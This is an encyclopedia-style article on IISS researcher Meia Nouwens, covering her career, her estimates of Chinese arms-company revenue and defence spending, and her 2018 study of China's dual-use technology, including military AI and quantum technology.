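# Meia Nouwens: career and work on Chinese defence policy

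## Education, EU postings and posts at the IISS

Meia Nouwens researches the Chinese military at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, where she leads the China Programme and is Senior Fellow for Chinese Security and Defence Policy. She studies the modernisation of China's armed forces, the companies that supply them, and how civilian technology reaches the military. Before joining the IISS, she worked for the European Union in Taipei and Wellington, and she also spent about four years as a private consultant on conflict resolution and reconstruction. She has given evidence on China's military to the British Parliament and the US Congress, and she presents the IISS podcast.

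The IISS was founded in 1958 and has offices in London, Washington, Singapore and Bahrain, according to the page of its podcast *Sounds Strategic*. It is a charity that publishes data and analysis on armed forces and conflicts and brings ministers, officials and experts together to talk. Its best-known meetings are the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, where defence ministers discuss Asian security, and the Manama Dialogue in Bahrain, which deals with the Middle East. The IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 September 2021* (2021) lists 110 events in five countries, attended by 8,912 people, in a year when the pandemic forced the cancellation of the Shangri-La Dialogue. In the report, the trustees say that governments, companies, charitable foundations and individuals fund the institute, and they commit it to independence from all of them.

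*The Military Balance* is the IISS's annual assessment of the world's armed forces and defence budgets. Nouwens contributes to its assessments of China, according to her profile at the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy institute. The 62nd edition, published in February 2021, covered 171 countries and included an essay on one of her main subjects, China's civil–military integration, the policy of joining civilian and military research and industry. The book is backed by a database, *Military Balance Plus*, in which subscribers can follow the figures over several years. By 2021 the database's ten-year spending projections covered more than 85% of world defence spending.

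### Why the figures are estimates

People outside China who study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have to work with large gaps in information. One example is the Strategic Support Force, a branch that China set up in 2015 for space, cyber and information operations and has since dissolved. In a brochure on the Chinese forces, the IISS estimates the branch's strength at 145,000 people and acknowledges that little is publicly known about it. The IISS was also unsure how work was divided between the branch and the civilian Ministry of State Security, to which it says responsibility for industrial espionage has "likely" passed.

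Intentions are even harder to judge. China is clearly enlarging its nuclear arsenal, but the speed, scope and purpose of the build-up remain uncertain, according to *China's Nuclear Arsenal and European Security*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London defence institute. Politics at the top of the PLA is about as opaque. *Making sense of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg, 2026) collects explanations for the senior military leader's fall from outside experts who follow the PLA professionally but had to infer the cause from a single public event. Most saw a power struggle in which Xi Jinping removed a man with too much influence. Some pointed to corruption or disagreement over Taiwan, either as the real reason or as an additional one.

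In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) recalls a recent conference on the PLA where people kept asking how China would react if the United States changed its force posture or struck certain places. Morris had heard similar questions in dozens of wargames. Anyone who answers them is extrapolating from a patchy record. Much of Nouwens's research starts with things that are easier to count, such as the revenues of Chinese arms companies, which she estimated with Lucie Béraud-Sudreau.

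### Degrees, languages and early jobs

Nouwens has degrees in international relations and Chinese studies. The fullest account of them is in *Meia Nouwens*, a profile from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group concerned with nuclear risks in the region. She took a BA (Honours) in international relations and political science at Macquarie University in Sydney. Her master's in international relations and diplomacy is from Leiden University, which taught the course with Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations. She also has an MPhil in modern Chinese studies from Oxford, which offered it jointly with Peking University. Her published biographies all list the three degrees in this order, presumably the order in which she took them, but none gives the years.

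She is bilingual in English and Dutch and proficient in Mandarin, Spanish and French, according to *Meia Nouwens Bio* (January 2023), issued by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Mandarin is the most relevant to her work, since much of the open material on the PLA and its suppliers exists only in Chinese.

Her early career is harder to put in sequence. It has three known parts:

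- about four years as a private-sector consultant in security and defence, with a focus on conflict resolution and on reconstruction after conflicts
- a post as trade analyst at the EU's delegation to New Zealand, in Wellington
- a post as policy officer at the European Economic and Trade Office in Taipei

The two EU posts were with the European External Action Service, the Union's diplomatic service. The Taipei office does not have the usual name of a diplomatic mission because the EU has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but in practice it represents the Union there. Of her jobs before the IISS, the Taipei post was the most relevant to the work she did next, because much outside analysis of the PLA focuses on a possible conflict over Taiwan.

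Taipei was probably also the last of the three. *Meia Nouwens*, a profile from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, written while she was still a research fellow, mentions only Taipei as the place where she worked before the IISS, and doesn't date the four years of consulting. *Meia Nouwens*, a profile from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, puts the External Action Service directly before the IISS, and the consulting before or alongside the External Action Service. It also mentions work for unnamed international organisations. The likeliest order is therefore consulting, Wellington, Taipei, but Wellington's place is a guess, because the biographies that include both EU posts don't say which came first, and there are no dates for the posts or the consulting.

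### Research Fellow and joint lead of the China Security Project

No published biography gives the year in which Nouwens joined the IISS. The earliest dated one, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2020), introduced her on 6 February 2020 as Research Fellow for Chinese Defence Policy and Military Modernisation. She appears to have been at the institute by 2018, when she and Helena Legarda of MERICS published a joint report on Chinese dual-use (civilian and military) technology. She also discussed the economics of China's military development with Kori Schake on one of the first IISS podcasts, an undated sixth episode titled *How to think about China*.

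As a Research Fellow, she worked in the IISS's Defence and Military Analysis Programme, which studies military capabilities, defence spending, procurement and industry, and the effects of new technology. She focused on Chinese defence policy and China's ability to use military power abroad. According to the Lowy Institute, she also co-led the China Security Project, which the IISS ran with MERICS.

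MERICS is a research institute on contemporary China, so the project paired its China specialists with the IISS's military specialists. Legarda was Nouwens's regular partner at MERICS. They wrote the technology report together and another on what China's rise as a security actor means for NATO. In the IISS podcast *NATO's China challenge*, recorded on 17 November 2020, they discussed the history of NATO's relationship with China from the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade onwards. Nouwens seems to have been joint lead of the project during these years. Her later biographies, which date from 2021 on where they have dates, don't mention the project. This is weak evidence that her part in it had ended, because short biographies leave out a great deal.

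### Senior Fellow and head of the China Programme

Nouwens was still a Research Fellow in February 2020, and MERICS used the same title in its undated presentation of the NATO report. By 9 October 2021 she had been promoted within the same field. When she spoke to the Defence and Security Committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly that day, the Assembly introduced her as Senior Fellow for Chinese Defence Policy and Military Modernisation. (The Assembly's page, *NOUVENS Meia*, misspells her surname.)

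By January 2023, when the USCC issued its biography of her, Nouwens's title had broadened to Senior Fellow for Chinese Security and Defence Policy, and she was head of the China Programme. The USCC also described a broader range of work, covering China's defence industry and innovation, relations across the Taiwan Strait, China's dealings with its region and the wider world, and the institute's research on the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of building infrastructure abroad) and its telecoms and data side, the Digital Silk Road.

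The programme was new. In its annual report for the year to September 2021, the IISS listed twelve research programmes, including Asia-Pacific, South Asia and a Japan Chair, but none for China. Several of them covered China as part of their work. The Defence and Military Analysis Programme finished a project on the Digital Silk Road in February 2021. The geo-economics programme had launched a database and interactive map of the Digital Silk Road in November 2020 and was extending them to the whole Belt and Road. The Asia-Pacific programme followed the South China Sea dispute, and the Japan Chair was writing about Japan's security policy towards China.

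ICDS describes Nouwens, as head of the China Programme, as leading research on China across departments and the IISS's five offices. APLN describes her as leading the institute's cross-disciplinary research on China and Taiwan. Both descriptions suggest that she coordinates work with colleagues, who may sit in other programmes, in addition to doing her own research. None of these accounts states how many people work for the China Programme or what it costs.

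The programme's starting date is also uncertain. The programme is missing from the list of September 2021, and she was leading it in January 2023. For her talk at Oxford on 22 February 2022 about the strengths and weaknesses of PLA modernisation, Oxford Talks' page *Meia Nouwens* linked to a staff profile that the IISS then kept under Defence and Military Analysis. If the link was current, she moved to the new programme during the following eleven months. This is only weak evidence, because web addresses often stay in use after the departments they refer to have closed.

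### Position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Nouwens is still at the IISS. The institute's *Sounds Strategic* page lists her as the host of two episodes from that autumn, one on its third Prague Defence Summit and one on its study of the Gulf after the war with Iran. The page does not give her job title. The latest dated source that does is *Takeaways from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), a podcast interview that introduced her as Senior Fellow for Chinese Security and Defence Policy. APLN gives the same title and adds that she leads the China Programme. Its profile is undated but lists the US Congress among the bodies she has testified before. The USCC noted in January 2023 that she had not yet testified before it, so the APLN profile is probably later than that note. There is no sign that she has changed posts since then.

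Searches for her work also turn up Veerle Nouwens, a different person who works in an overlapping field, also at the IISS. Veerle was a Senior Research Fellow at RUSI, where she set up the Indo-Pacific Programme, before moving to the IISS. In June 2023 she was leading the institute's Indo-Pacific defence and strategy work from Singapore, according to USCC's *Veerle Nouwens Biography* (2023). She has since become Executive Director of IISS–Asia, the institute's Singapore office, according to Fulcrum's profile *Veerle Nouwens*.

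Meia and Veerle Nouwens are easy to mix up, and a reference to "Nouwens, IISS" on Chinese defence policy could mean either of them. The USCC published biographies of both within six months, both have given interviews about the Shangri-La Dialogue, and they appeared together on *Sounds Strategic* in 2025 and 2026, with Meia as host and Veerle as guest. Meia did the work on China's arms industry and on civilian technology in the PLA.

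## Estimating the size of China's arms industry and military budget

China's biggest arms makers are state-owned conglomerates that also make cars, chemicals and other civilian goods. They publish their total revenue but rarely say how much comes from the military. Largely for this reason, the main international rankings of arms companies long left them out. Nouwens worked on the problem with Lucie Béraud-Sudreau, then her colleague at the IISS, a specialist in the defence industry and arms-export policy, according to the author's note to her chapter *The European defence industry in an era of great power competition*.

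The main result is *Weighing Giants*, a journal article by Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens (2021) that first appeared online in June 2019. They estimated the Chinese defence groups' defence revenue, the part of their income that comes from military goods and services. They argued that nobody had measured the value of the Chinese defence industry against that of the leading foreign firms.

### From total revenue to defence revenue

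The American trade publication Defense News, which used the pair's figures for its annual list of the world's top 100 defence companies, described how they worked:

1. They collected the total revenue of eight groups from company and government reports, Chinese financial media and foreign news reports.
2. They went through hundreds of subsidiaries and narrowed them down to 460 mid-level ones.
3. They classed each of these as mainly military or mainly civilian.
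4. They assumed that the military share of a group's subsidiaries was also the military share of its revenue.

For example, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which makes most of the country's military aircraft, had total revenue of 403.5 billion yuan ($59.7 billion) in 2017. The pair put the military share at 37.5%, which gives defence revenue of about 151 billion yuan ($22.4 billion).

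Nouwens and Béraud-Sudreau could check their estimates against outside figures for only one of the eight groups, China North Industries Group (NORINCO), the largest maker of land weapons. NORINCO reported that 80.8% of its revenue was civilian, which leaves 19.2% for the military. The pair's estimate was close to this, which is encouraging, and Béraud-Sudreau told Defense News that "we think this methodology is viable".

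The fourth step is the weak point because it counts subsidiaries without considering their size. For a hypothetical group with revenue of 100 billion yuan and five military and five civilian subsidiaries, the method gives 50 billion yuan of defence revenue. But if each military subsidiary earned 16 billion and each civilian one 4 billion, the true figure would be 80 billion. If those revenues were reversed, it would be 20 billion. The method therefore understates defence revenue when the military subsidiaries are larger than the civilian ones and overstates it when they are smaller. NORINCO's subsidiaries may have been similar enough in size to keep the errors small.

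### Places in the world rankings

The pair published their first results in August 2018. Defense News reported that seven of the eight groups each had more than $5 billion in defence revenue and would have been among the world's 20 largest defence companies in rankings for 2016, including one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nouwens thought the Chinese groups were still some way behind the largest Western companies. She also warned against reading the result as a sudden rise, because the sector had been reorganised over decades.

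In 2019 the groups entered the *Defense News* list, with combined defence revenue of about $97 billion for 2018. China ranked second to the United States by country, and its total was slightly less than the roughly $100 billion earned by the European companies on the list. AVIC ranked fifth among all companies. Two of the groups, both shipbuilders, merged that November.

Nouwens told Defense News that collecting the 2018 data had been much harder than in earlier years, and that one company had blocked access to its website from outside China. She didn't know whether this was deliberate. If it was, better calculations would not solve the problem, because the method depends on information the companies make public.

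The pair found that Chinese industry, despite its large revenues, lagged technically in aircraft engines, naval propulsion and combat-management systems (the software and electronics a warship's crew uses to track targets and direct weapons). Beijing was trying to close the gaps through new innovation centres at home and partnerships abroad, including one with the Ukrainian engine maker Motor Sich. In *Weighing Giants*, Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens argued that the leadership's industrial reforms targeted shortcomings that China had itself identified.

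The Chinese arms groups had little influence on the world market despite their revenue, nearly all of which came from Beijing. Exports went mostly to Pakistan (36%), Bangladesh, Myanmar and Algeria. Nouwens doubted that the groups would soon become global players, because countries aligned with the United States would not want to give up that alignment for Chinese weapons. Drones were an exception for a time because China offered them for far less than its competitors did. Nouwens also told Defense News, in an interview for the 2020 list, that the industry was bloated, with some conglomerates running hospitals and schools.

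### SIPRI's alternative

In January 2020 SIPRI published rival estimates in *Estimating the Arms Sales of Chinese Companies* (Tian and Su 2020). Tian and Su credited Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens with the first such study based on Chinese sources. They treated a group's total sales minus its reported civilian sales as its arms sales, whereas the earlier study had counted subsidiaries.

The companies usually list the remainder as "other" in their documents. NORINCO says in its report that this category involves confidential information that it withholds to protect national interests. Tian and Su also compared the listed categories with the products on the companies' websites and found that the products missing from the lists were weapons.

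China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which makes radars and military communications systems, brought in 203.9 billion yuan from its main business in 2017. Of this, 119.6 billion was civilian, which leaves 84.3 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in arms sales. AVIC's arms sales were harder to estimate because its documents divide revenue into whole aircraft, non-aircraft products and services, without separating military from civilian. Tian and Su counted all the whole aircraft as arms and none of the rest. This includes a few civilian aircraft and leaves out military parts such as avionics, and they thought the result was probably too low.

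Tian and Su had wanted to cover seven companies but found credible financial information for only four, leaving out the missile maker CASIC and the two shipbuilders. Counting subsidiaries requires less information from the companies, so Nouwens and her co-author could cover eight groups. The table gives both sets of estimates for 2017, as Tian and Su compared them, and Nouwens and her co-author's 2018 figures from the Defense News list. Percentages are the military share of total revenue.

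| Group | Main military products | Pair's estimate, 2017 ($bn) | SIPRI's estimate, 2017 ($bn) | Pair's estimate, 2018 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Aircraft | 22.4 (38%) | 20.1 (34%) | 24.9 |
| NORINCO | Armoured vehicles, artillery, ammunition | 13.9 (22%) | 17.2 (27%) | 14.8 |
| China South Industries Group (CSGC) | Armoured vehicles, small arms | 13.8 (31%) | 4.6 (10%) | 12.0 |
| China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) | Missiles, space systems | 11.0 (32%) | – | 12.1 |
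| CETC | Radars, electronics | 9.3 (31%) | 12.2 (40%) | 10.3 |
| China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC) | Warships, submarines | 9.1 (20%) | – | 9.8 |
| China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) | Missiles, space systems, drones | 7.3 (21%) | – | 8.1 |
| China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) | Warships | 4.7 (16%) | – | 5.0 |
| Total | | 91.5 | 54.1 | 97.0 |

For the four groups in both studies, the pair's total is $59.4 billion and SIPRI's is $54.1 billion, a difference of about 10%. Tian and Su took this as a sign that both sets of estimates were robust. That seems a little generous, because much of the agreement comes from errors that cancel out. The pair's figure is $9.2 billion higher for CSGC and $2.3 billion higher for AVIC, but $3.3 billion lower for NORINCO and $2.9 billion lower for CETC. The totals are more reliable than the figures for single companies,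 but less reliable than a 10% gap suggests.

This also makes the NORINCO check seem weaker. Tian and Su calculated a military share of 27% from the company's bond prospectus, while the civilian share that NORINCO gave elsewhere implies 19.2%. The pair's 22% is between the two.

### The case of CSGC

The two methods differ most on CSGC, whose figures also change strangely over time. In the 2018 study it was the largest Chinese defence company, with about $22 billion, apparently for 2016. The pair estimated $13.8 billion for 2017 and $12 billion for 2018.

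The level is easier to explain than the fall. CSGC sells many cars, and SIPRI estimated that civilian business made up about 90% of its revenue in 2017. If 31% of its subsidiaries were military but earned only 10% of the revenue, the average civilian subsidiary earned about four times as much as the average military one. This reverses the sizes in the invented example and suggests that the pair's figure for CSGC was much too high in every year.

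Nearly all of the fall happened between 2016 and 2017, when SIPRI's figure for CSGC also dropped, from $8.1 billion to $4.6 billion. Tian and Su could not pinpoint the reason. In the method used by Nouwens and her co-author, defence revenue can fall only if the group's total revenue falls or the military share of its subsidiaries does. If that share was already 31% in 2016, then $22 billion implies total revenue of about $71 billion, against $44.5 billion a year later. That fall would be enough to produce the whole drop, even if CSGC sold as many weapons as before. But Nouwens and her co-author may also have classed the subsidiaries differently between the first study and the finished article. SIPRI's drop makes a fall in total revenue, or at least some real change in the company's accounts, the more likely explanation, since Tian and Su didn't count subsidiaries.

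The two research efforts later overlapped. By December 2020 Béraud-Sudreau was writing for SIPRI, where she and Tian worked on a paper together. *Mapping the International Presence of the World's Largest Arms Companies* (Béraud-Sudreau, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2020) found that the major Chinese companies still had few operations abroad. SIPRI has since added Chinese companies to its Top 100, with figures going back to 2015.

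### What China spends on its armed forces

China publishes a defence budget every year, but it gives little detail and leaves out some military spending. ASPI Strategist's *The known unknowns of China's defence budget* (2020) found only two official sources on how the money is divided, a UN database with figures for 2006–13 and a Chinese white paper with figures for 2010–17. Transparency International UK gave the budget 1.5 points out of 12 for openness, compared with 11 for the United States and 12 for New Zealand.

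The IISS published *Assessing Chinese Defence Spending: Proposals for New Methodologies* in March 2020. A later academic citation lists Nouwens as its only author, although it covers a similar subject to her work with Béraud-Sudreau.

*China's 2019 Defence White Paper* (2019) is the best guide to what the institute was adding to the official budget at that time. The commentary appears to come from the IISS but survives on an unofficial blog. It starts from the central and local defence budgets and adds purchases of foreign weapons, an estimate for military research and development, and the central budget of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. For 2017 this gave 1.41 trillion yuan ($209 billion), about 35% more than the official figure. The additions also raised the estimate of military spending over the previous decade to 1.7–1.8% of GDP, compared with the official 1.2–1.3%.

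The estimate depends heavily on which items are added to the official budget. SIPRI's figure for the same year, 2017, was $228 billion, 51% above the official $151 billion. It included about $30 billion for the People's Armed Police, $23 billion for extra research and development, and $15 billion for demobilising soldiers and paying their pensions. SIPRI was then still using an approach from 1999, which it revised in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021). The paper put spending in 2019 at 1.66 trillion yuan ($240 billion), 37% above the official $175 billion. This brought SIPRI much closer to the IISS, and the two institutes have stayed fairly close since. *The Military Balance 2022* put 2021 spending 33% above the official figure, and SIPRI put 2022 spending 27% above the official figure for that year.

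Once the budget lines are added up, the total has to be converted into a common currency to compare it with another country's. Most comparisons convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate, but soldiers' pay and many Chinese-made goods cost less in China than in the United States. Suppose China pays 50,000 soldiers 7 billion yuan, which is $1 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. If the US Army would pay $3 billion for the same number, the exchange rate makes the Chinese force look a third as large as it is. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by using the relative prices of goods in the two countries. But the usual parity rates are based on prices across the whole economy, which are a poor guide to the price of a destroyer or an imported engine.

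The IISS held a workshop on the problem with leading defence economists. The resulting paper, *Military Expenditure* (2022), also covered transparency and defence price inflation, and the institute was careful not to present it as a consensus among the participants. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a separate index of military costs. They argued that market exchange rates may not suit a centralised economy in which state-owned companies make goods that never reach an open market (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). Their estimate for 2020 was significantly higher than those produced by other prominent methods.

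The highest of these later estimates with a clear dollar figure is about $474 billion for 2024, from an academic essay that the Lowy Institute has cited. The IISS puts China's official budget for 2026 at $273 billion. A few missing budget lines are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so the essay's figure probably also reflects a different treatment of prices. It isn't directly comparable with the IISS and SIPRI totals.

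Estimates of military spending also offer a rough check on the arms-revenue figures, since the Chinese state is the groups' main customer. Tian and Su added a guess for the shipbuilders to their four companies and got $70–80 billion for 2017, or 30–35% of SIPRI's spending estimate. This matched the procurement share that China had reported to the United Nations. But their total leaves out CASIC and CASC, the two missile and space groups. Adding the $18.3 billion that Nouwens and her co-author estimated for those two raises the total to about $88–98 billion, around 40% of spending. Nouwens and her co-author's own total for 2017 is also 40% of spending. Exports may account for some of the excess over the reported share, but both revenue estimates may also be somewhat high, or China may spend more on weapons than it reports.

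### Falling revenue and the recovery of 2025

On 5 November 2026 Béraud-Sudreau, by then back at the IISS, and Nouwens published a new analysis, which the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026). They found that China's defence spending had grown by 32% in real terms over five years, while defence revenue had fallen at four of the seven large groups. In constant 2015 yuan, revenue between 2021 and 2025 fell by 16% at CSGC, 14% at CASC and 10% at NORINCO. CASIC's fell by 4% between 2019 and 2023. Revenue rose by 18% at AVIC and 5% at the merged shipbuilder CSSC. CETC's revenue also rose sharply, mainly because it had taken over a telecoms group, Potevio, in 2021.

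The pair gave two reasons, the first of which was a change in pricing. Contracts for major weapons used to go to a single supplier, who charged the cost plus a 5% profit. A supplier earned 5 million yuan on a vehicle that cost 100 million to build and 6 million on one that cost 120 million, so it had no reason to cut costs. Under rules introduced in 2019, the PLA has made more use of tenders and competitive negotiation. Several subsidiaries have reported lower prices as a result, so a group's revenue can fall even when it delivers the same number of weapons.

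The second reason was the anti-corruption campaign, which removed senior managers across the industry and delayed or stopped projects. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Chinese companies' combined arms revenue fell by 10% in 2024, after corruption allegations led to major contracts being postponed or cancelled. NORINCO's arms revenue fell by 31%. The eight Chinese companies' total was $88.3 billion, according to OODA Loop's *China's scandal-hit weapons firms drag down regional sales in record-breaking year*.

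SIPRI's latest figures, released on 7 December 2026, show a modest recovery. The eight Chinese companies' arms revenue rose 3.2% in 2025 to $98 billion, according to VnExpress's report on the release, *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026). The Aero Engine Corporation of China was the only large group to lose revenue, and it blamed late deliveries and unstable demand for its fall of 3.4% to $6.1 billion. The world total grew faster, by 7.7% to $766 billion, according to *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva and colleagues, 2026), which makes the Chinese share about 13%.

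A rise from $88.3 billion to $98 billion would be 11%, not 3.2%. SIPRI adjusts its growth rates for inflation and calculates them for the companies on its current list, so the totals in successive releases can't be compared directly. Exchange rates and revised company data probably also explain some of the difference.

Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens expect the purges to fade and revenue to grow again under the five-year plan for 2026–30. SIPRI's Xiao Liang is also fairly confident about most of the groups, which have finished replacing their managers, but thinks some advanced missile programmes could still face delays. The pair have the least data on missiles, with nothing after 2023 for the cruise-missile maker CASIC.

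## Civilian technology, AI and the Chinese military

Some of what Chinese arms groups sell to the PLA originates with drone makers, software companies and university laboratories that have mostly civilian customers. Nouwens studied this overlap with Helena Legarda, an analyst of Chinese foreign and security policy at MERICS. *Emerging technology dominance* (2018) covered six fields of dual-use technology: space, cyber, quantum technology, artificial intelligence (AI), automated systems and robotics. They wanted to know what China's progress meant for the European Union, whereas most earlier work had dealt with the rivalry between China and the United States.

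### From state plan to weapon

The process starts when the Communist Party picks priority sectors in its five-year plans and in programmes such as Made in China 2025. That programme named ten sectors, including robotics, aerospace and information technology. Officials then set targets for each sector. In industrial robotics, Chinese products had to reach half of the domestic market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

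The Chinese government backs its targets with public money. Nouwens and Legarda cite an estimate that since 2014 the central government had announced 1.7 trillion yuan (about $250 billion) to develop strategic sectors and acquire foreign technology. At least 21 cities and five provinces had pledged another $6 billion for robotics. Procurement rules, technical standards and data laws keep many foreign competitors out of the Chinese market or push them into joint ventures with local companies. Under this protection, the state builds up "national champions" such as Baidu and Tencent, which also get capital on good terms from state banks.

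Companies can fill the remaining gaps by buying or stealing technology abroad. In 2008 a Chinese railway company bought Dynex, a British maker of high-power semiconductors. Dynex's technology was reportedly fundamental to the electromagnetic catapults for the PLA Navy's new aircraft carrier. In 2018 American officials reported that Chinese hackers had stolen plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile from a US Navy contractor. Nouwens and Legarda wrote that China had come to see Europe as something like a "technology piggybank".

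The last step is civil–military integration, which China calls civil–military fusion. Under Xi Jinping the government has lowered the barriers that kept private companies out of arms production, and in 2017 the party set up a central commission to run the policy. In one of their examples, the state-owned electronics group CETC launched what was then the world's largest fixed-wing drone swarm in 2017, using drones that Skywalker Technology, a private company, made for the commercial market.

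Nouwens and Legarda show in detail what the state planned and paid for. They have less evidence that the plans caused the progress, and drones, one of China's biggest successes, are a poor example of that effect. They report that China had overtaken the United States in drone patents by 2012, three years before Made in China 2025. They also attribute the PLA's versions of the American Predator drone to corporate espionage rather than to policies promoting Chinese innovation. Private companies still had trouble working with the state-owned groups that dominated the defence sector.

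### AI and quantum technology in 2018

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. Nouwens and Legarda summarise the goals as overtaking the West by 2025 and leading the world by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion yuan ($1.6 trillion). The industry ministry followed in December with a three-year action plan for combining information technology with manufacturing. The science ministry formed an "AI national team" of companies, in which Baidu was to build an open platform for self-driving cars that smaller firms could use.

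Nouwens and Legarda thought China was well placed to reach its goals. Chinese companies had accounted for 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017. To illustrate China's advantage in collecting data, they noted that it had 1.4 billion mobile phone users, compared with 427 million in the United States. Both figures are now dated, and the number of phone users was always a poor guide to military strength. Phones record what people buy, say and look at. They don't provide the recordings of submarines that a program needs to pick one out from background noise.

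The 2017 plan promotes civil–military fusion but does not go into military applications. Nouwens and Legarda expected the PLA to use AI in several ways:

- in combat drones and drone swarms
- in missiles with "fire-and-forget" modes, which need no guidance from the crew after launch
- in cyber-attacks
- in monitoring and early-warning systems
- in command, to support "system-of-systems" warfare, in which sensors, headquarters and weapons work as one network and the enemy's network is a main target

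Two Chinese writers they quote, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, had larger ambitions for AI. They predicted that "brain supremacy", the ability to interfere with an enemy's thinking, would replace dominance on land, at sea and in the air as the central idea of warfare. This is a theory about future war and is little evidence of what the PLA could do in 2018.

Nouwens and Legarda were more cautious about quantum technology. China had launched the first quantum satellite in 2016 and built a communications link between Beijing and Shanghai that could one day use quantum cryptography to protect military messages. China was also reportedly investing in quantum radar, which might detect stealth aircraft. But the link was not fully operational, and no one had yet used quantum technology in military operations. Nouwens and Legarda warned against overstating China's progress and doubted whether most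 of these technologies would change warfare as much as people assumed.

### Advice to the European Union

In 2018 only 12 of the EU's 28 member states screened foreign investments for security risks. Governments also decided on their own export licences and told one another only about refusals. Nouwens and Legarda wanted the EU to protect its technology better and to produce more of it:

- make investment screening binding, or start with a group of willing states and reward them with EU research money
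- tighten export controls and agree on a definition of "dual-use" with countries such as the United States and Australia
- strengthen cyber defences
- continue research with China, but restrict the most sensitive fields and settle the ownership of data and patents in advance
- assess Europe's future technological needs, then fund dual-use research and technical education to meet them

The case for common screening is strong. After the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robotics company Kuka in 2016, Germany tightened its rules. In August 2018 it stopped another Chinese company from buying Leifeld, whose machines shape metal for the aerospace industry. But a buyer that fails in Germany can look for a similar company in a member state that doesn't screen.

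Export controls are harder to defend because much ordinary machinery has military uses. Chinese factories build German civilian marine engines under licence, and the PLA Navy reportedly uses them in its Song-class submarines. A ban broad enough to cover such engines would disrupt much ordinary trade. Australian exporters were already complaining that licence restrictions hurt their business with China, and Australian academics defended their joint research. European governments that depend on Chinese trade had similar reasons to resist controls.

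Controls would also have made no difference in one of the report's main cases. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first proposed a quantum satellite to the European Space Agency, which was too slow to decide. He then took the idea to a Chinese team led by Pan Jianwei, his former doctoral student, and China launched the satellite. Faster European funding might have kept the project in Europe, so the case is a much better argument for the spending proposals than for the restrictions.

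The report also contains a legal mistake. Nouwens and Legarda blame weak controls partly on the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on arms exports, which they describe as a political decision older than the Maastricht Treaty. The treaty dates from 1992, and the EU replaced the code with a binding common position in 2008. The arms embargo on China comes from a separate 1989 declaration. That declaration is only political, so their main point, that governments can interpret the embargo differently, still holds.

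The EU moved slowly in the direction they recommended on screening. As they had feared, its 2019 regulation left the final decision with national governments. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in every member state.

### The questions of 2018 in 2026

Nouwens and Legarda ended their account of each technology with questions under the heading "What to watch for". One question was when BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, would cover the whole world. The target was 2020, and China opened the global service in July of that year. Europe had apparently helped China develop BeiDou without intending to. China joined the EU's Galileo navigation project in 2003 and contributed €200 million. By the time the EU excluded it in 2007, China had obtained dual-use information that reportedly went into BeiDou.

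They also asked whether BeiDou would replace GPS in countries along the Belt and Road. BeiDou hasn't needed to, since ordinary receivers can use several systems at once. It lets the PLA navigate and guide weapons without relying on an American signal.

Another question was whether the PLA would use autonomous vehicles in national exercises such as Stride, at the Zhurihe training base. Pilot training provides a partial answer, as China has introduced simulated uncrewed wingmen for its fighter pilots, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). Simulators let pilots practise the tactics, but they don't test whether the aircraft and their data links would survive in combat.

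Nouwens and Legarda also asked whether China would use underwater drones to defend its claims in the East and South China Seas. China does have large ones. SOFREP's *China’s Victory Day Parade Was a Live-Fire Syllabus for Future War* identifies the long-range HSU100 and AJX002 among the equipment shown in Beijing in September 2025. Almost a year later, a coastguard paper proposed defending islands in the South China Sea with aerial, surface and underwater drones, as reported in The Star's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (2026).

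They also wondered whether robots would replace soldiers in combat as well as in logistics. The same parade included strike drones, uncrewed boats and "robotic wolves" for hunting enemy soldiers, according to Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025). Parades are weak evidence, because a government chooses what to display and doesn't have to show that the machines work in combat. Changes in budgets and units are stronger evidence. In *Learning Without Bleeding* (2026), Lee and Bondar trace how the PLA has turned lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, procurement, hardware and force structure.

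The 2018 argument has held up best on industrial capacity. Nouwens and Legarda expected cheap robotic systems to let the PLA put many more machines on a battlefield. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, goes further in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary RUSI published in August 2026. He thinks China is the power that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. Even if he is right about China's manufacturing capacity, the PLA would still have to command that many machines in combat.

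### The Digital Silk Road

One of the 2018 questions about AI was whether China would use the telecoms networks it was building abroad to collect more data. Nouwens soon led a larger IISS research project on those networks, which are known as the Digital Silk Road.

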